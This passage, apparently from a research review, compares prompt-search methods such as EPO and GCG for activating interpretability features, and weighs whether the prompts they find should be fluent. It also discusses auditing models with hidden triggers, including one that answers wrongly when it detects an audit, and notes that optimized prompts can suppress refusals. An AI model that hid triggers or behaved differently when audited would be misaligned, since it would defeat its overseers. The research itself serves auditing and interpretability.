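But EPO was ahead before the band removed any prompts. Over all prompts, its activations averaged 3.33 times the activation of the strongest natural example, compared with 2.18 times for GCG. Within the band, the averages were 3.11 and 2.11. A few latents with very high ratios heavily influence these averages, but they still suggest that the fluency rule was not the only reason for EPO's success.

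The other differences help explain why GCG did better in the later study. GCG's six independent prompts gave it more chances to escape a bad start. Cardoso and colleagues also included layers 3, 7 and 11, which the other study left out. GCG was the strongest of the earlier methods in the first layers and became weaker towards the last. We therefore can't tell from the two win rates how much of the reversal comes from the scoring rule.

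*ContextBench* gives a cleaner test in its story task, where it reports results for the same prompts with and without the band. Over all prompts, EPO and GPT-4o changed the model's predictions about equally, improving the logit difference by an average of 2.40 and 2.39. Within the band, EPO's average fell to 1.80, while GPT-4o's was 2.41. EPO's best result also fell, from 19.19 to 11.28. None of GCG's story prompts fell within the band, so GCG dropped out of the ranking.

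For SAE latents, the band was meant to select fluent text but instead removed many of GPT-4o's best prompts. Its 612 prompts averaged 0.68 times the activation of the strongest natural example. The 261 inside the band averaged only 0.45, so the excluded prompts must have averaged about 0.85.

### When the target is mean activation

In their main experiment, Graham and colleagues measured a latent by its activation on the most active token. When they instead used the mean activation over all tokens and kept the same band, GCG moved ahead of EPO, beating it on 68.4 per cent of latents.

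One likely reason is repetition. In a 36-token prompt, an activation of 36 on one token and zero on the rest gives a mean of 1, while an activation of 5 on every token gives a mean of 5. The search can therefore raise the mean by repeating whatever activates the latent, and repeated text also has a low cross-entropy. This could let GCG produce eligible prompts without any fluency penalty. With the mean as its target, it had them for 98 latents, up from 80 before. Graham and colleagues also observed a cluster of GCG prompts with high mean activation and relatively low cross-entropy, but they do not report how repetitive these prompts were.

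Another possible reason is that GCG had more attempts. In the published counts, GCG has 2,391 prompts in this experiment and 306 in the main one, while EPO's total rose only from 838 to 1,196. The paper does not explain the difference. GCG's lead was also modest, with a median score of 4.70 against EPO's 4.14. Graham and colleagues found the mean a worse target overall and preferred the maximum, partly because the natural examples they used for comparison had been selected by maximum activation.

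### Does a feature search need fluent text?

Cardoso and colleagues suggest that a fluency penalty might help a feature search either by keeping it from getting stuck among poor prompts or by excluding prompts that activate the feature strongly but reveal nothing about it. They varied the penalty's weight, λ, from 0.3 to 9 on 50 latents. Stronger penalties lowered GCG's activations, which is evidence against the first idea. Lowering the cross-entropy by 5 nats adds as much to the objective as 1.5 units of activation when λ is 0.3, and as much as 45 units when λ is 9.

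The choice of latents makes this result more convincing. All 50 came from the last three layers sampled, and 27 were among the hardest two fifths, where GCG without a penalty had approached the strongest natural example slowly or never reached it. If a penalty could free a stuck search, these latents should have been a good place to see it.

However, the sweep tested only constant penalties and only self-perplexity. ADAPT applies its penalty gradually and reached a higher activation than plain GCG on 70.4 per cent of the 486 latents. This shows that a penalty applied this way need not prevent high activation. It does not show that the penalty helped, because ADAPT also differs from GCG in its starting prompts and in how it selects candidates.

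On the second idea, human raters found no clear gain in interpretability at λ = 1. Cardoso and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that a feature search may not need fluency. A prompt can make a model comply with a harmful request in several ways, such as by suppressing its tendency to refuse or diverting its attention. A feature search targets the exact part of the model that must respond, which they think already makes the search specific without an extra constraint on the text.

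The weakness of this argument is that a search can specify the feature without specifying what activates it. Thompson and colleagues hope for a version of EPO that finds prompts that activate the same feature through different parts of the model, which assumes that several routes exist. Cardoso and colleagues themselves note that the directions of SAE latents overlap, so one latent can interfere with another, especially at low activations. An unreadable prompt might therefore activate a latent partly through an unrelated one.

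A strong fluency penalty could worsen this interference if it lowers the activation, and lower activation was associated with worse ratings from human readers. A more readable prompt could therefore be a less reliable guide to the feature.

BEAST, another method in the same comparison, favours readable text without scoring its fluency. It builds a prompt by repeatedly adding tokens to which the model under study assigns high probability, then keeps the prompts with the highest activation. GCG beat BEAST on 56.4 per cent of latents overall, but BEAST was slightly better in the last layers, and the two methods often failed on different latents. So whether favouring likely tokens helps seems to depend on the latent.

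### What a search loses without strange tokens

Requiring fluency also made prompts less effective in a related kind of search. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) looked for prompts that would have the same effect as ordinary instructions. They had the chat model Vicuna-7B write 100 responses to each of 100 instructions. For each instruction, they then used GCG to look for a prompt that made those responses as probable as possible. They measured the match with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two prompts lead to exactly the same distribution of responses.

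One instruction was "Name two ways to aerate soil." GPT-4 read the responses and suggested the fluent prompt "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", which had a divergence of 19.4. The search found the unreadable prompt "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", which had a divergence of 3.7. GPT-4's prompt left out the request for two ways. The search's prompt includes "két", which is Hungarian for "two".

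When Melamed and colleagues added a fluency penalty based on the model's own probabilities, the prompts contained fewer strange tokens but matched the originals less well. The search without the penalty found the closer match for about 70 of the 100 instructions. Both versions started from GPT-4's suggestion, so the starting text does not explain the difference.

Restricting the vocabulary seemed to harm the match less. Melamed and colleagues removed the roughly 15,000 of the model's 32,000 tokens that never appeared in a collection of English text. This reduced the number of special characters without significantly changing the match. In a feature search, though, a similar restriction could rule out triggers such as "ejemplo".

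Melamed and colleagues replaced individual tokens with a marker for an unknown token and measured how much the responses changed. Replacing a token generally had a larger effect in the optimized prompts than in the original instructions, although they had expected a few recognizable words to account for most of the effect. A fluency penalty may therefore remove strange tokens that affect the model's responses even though they mean nothing to a reader.

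These prompts also worked on models that had no part in the search. GPT-4, the rater, gave the top score to 75 of 100 responses from Gemini Pro and 36 of 100 from Claude 3 Haiku. So unreadable text can use patterns that several models share. But the experiment concerned whole responses, and a single feature may depend on fewer tokens.

### The case for fluency

Graham and colleagues take the opposite view to Cardoso and colleagues. They expect fluent inputs to be more likely in real use and harder to detect, and they argue that fluent text reveals more about a model's mechanisms and points to patterns that generalize to other inputs. Natural-looking text is also needed to test whether a model behaves differently when it recognizes an audit, since obvious gibberish might reveal the test.

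Two of the SAE latents that Graham and colleagues studied show what readable prompts can reveal. Natural examples suggested that one latent responded mainly to recent celebrities, but EPO and its variants activated it more strongly with famous people from the past. Another latent had a misleading published description. The optimized prompts showed that this latent responded mostly to the number "1", which GPT-4o missed when it worked from the description. These cases support searching for prompts as well as reading natural examples. They give less support to making the prompts fluent, because the paper does not show that unreadable prompts would have hidden the same patterns.

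Their tests on models with hidden triggers offer a more direct comparison. For the model triggered by news headlines from 2023, GPT-4o rated how closely each method's prompts resembled such headlines. EPO scored 1.1 out of 10 and GCG scored 0. For a model with a one-word password, EPO found the word in 5.1 per cent of cases and GCG in 2.5 per cent. With 50 prompts per method, the difference is about one prompt. Neither method found passwords of two or three tokens.

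A better target helped much more. One model gave wrong answers when a system log suggested an audit. EPO never found this trigger when its target was the probability of the wrong answers. Graham and colleagues then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to find the direction in the model's activations associated with the trigger, and used that direction as the target. The new prompts were much closer to the intended trigger and nearly always made the model answer wrongly. However, training the probe required examples of the trigger, which a safety researcher usually doesn't have.

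A feature without a clear pattern also remains hard to explain when the prompts are fluent. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO on neuron 1000 in layer 3 of Pythia-12B and found strong responses to words for components, such as "subsystem", to list items such as "1:" and to the word "depending". They could not easily explain the neuron even from the prompts that activated it most. With a stricter judge, the search might have returned only the numbered lists, which are easy to predict, and made the neuron look simpler than it is.

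Part of the disagreement comes from different aims. Cardoso and colleagues want to know what a latent responds to, which an unreadable prompt can show as long as its important words are recognizable. Graham and colleagues see limited use in a prompt that no user would ever write, however strongly it activates the latent.

### A warning from image models

Researchers who study image models faced the same choice earlier. A program can start from random noise and change the pixels to activate a neuron, but without constraints the result is mostly noise with fine, meaningless patterns. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) orders the remedies by how strongly they constrain the image.

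| Constraint | How it works |
|---|---|
| None | The program changes the pixels freely |
| Frequency penalty | Lowers the score of pictures with a lot of fine detail |
| Robustness to transformations | Shifts, rotates or resizes the picture slightly before each step |
| Learned prior | Favours pictures that a model of real images considers likely |
| Natural examples | Selects existing pictures from a dataset |

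Even a weak constraint can remove patterns that the model responds to. A frequency penalty reduces noise, but it also discourages sharp edges, which some neurons detect. A fluency penalty can similarly discourage a misspelling or a foreign word that activates a feature.

The learned prior is the closest match to a fluency penalty. In one version, the program raises the neuron's activation and the picture's probability under the prior at the same time, as EPO does with text. Learned priors produce the most realistic pictures, but Olah and colleagues warn that a viewer may not be able to tell which parts came from the network under study and which from the prior.

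They also warn that stronger fluency constraints can bring back the misleading correlations found in natural examples. If most of the judge's training text on a subject is in French, a strong fluency penalty will tend to produce French prompts, which can make it hard to separate the subject from the language.

The fluency penalty adds wording to the prompt, and the choice of judge affects where that wording comes from. Under self-perplexity it reflects the model under study, though not necessarily the feature, while under reference-model perplexity some of it reflects the reference model instead. If the two models learned different associations with a subject, the same feature could appear to have different meanings depending on the judge.

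Researchers can partly separate the feature's contribution from the judge's by testing each token. For each position in a finished prompt, Thompson and colleagues used the gradient to choose 32 replacements and measured how the activation changed. If even the best replacement lowers the activation sharply, the exact token matters to the feature. If no replacement makes much difference, the token may be there mainly because it made the text more predictable. In their examples, the layer 2 neuron depended on the last few tokens, while the layer 12 and layer 17 neurons also depended on earlier text, especially the layer 17 neuron.

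### The missing comparison between judges

No published study appears to compare the same feature search under self-perplexity and under a reference model's perplexity. The closest evidence is a remark by Thompson and colleagues that larger judges gave more understandable prompts, but they published no measurements of this.

None of the 14 prompts for L10.N5 has a cross-entropy between 4.95 and 6.85. Once each judge's scores are adjusted for its own baseline, a second judge would therefore have to differ from Pythia-12B by at least 0.95 nats per token to move any prompt across the limit of 5.9. Over 12 tokens, that is 11.4 nats. If the whole difference came from one token, one judge's probability for that token would have to be about 90,000 times the other's.

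The prompt with "ejemplo" is closer to the limit of 9 nats. It would pass if a second judge scored it 0.66 nats per token lower, or about 8 nats lower over the whole prompt. A judge trained on more Spanish might account for part of that difference, but it would probably also have to assign higher probability to the garbled English before "ejemplo".

These margins apply only to finished prompts. During a search, the judge influences which tokens the program tries and which prompts it keeps in each of 300 rounds. A small disagreement in an early round could lead the search to a different prompt, so replacing the judge may have a much larger effect than the scores of finished prompts suggest.

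Testing this on one neuron would take little computing time. If the best fluent activations in the 60 runs were roughly normally distributed, their range of 8.6 units implies a standard deviation of about 1.9. About 55 runs with each judge would then give an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average difference of one unit. At 200 seconds per run, the 110 runs would take about six hours on a single graphics card, plus the second model's running time.

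A fair test would require adjusting the weight λ to each judge's baseline, so that equally unusual text receives a similar penalty. It would also require scoring all the finished prompts with both judges, since each search is likely to produce text that scores best with the judge it used.
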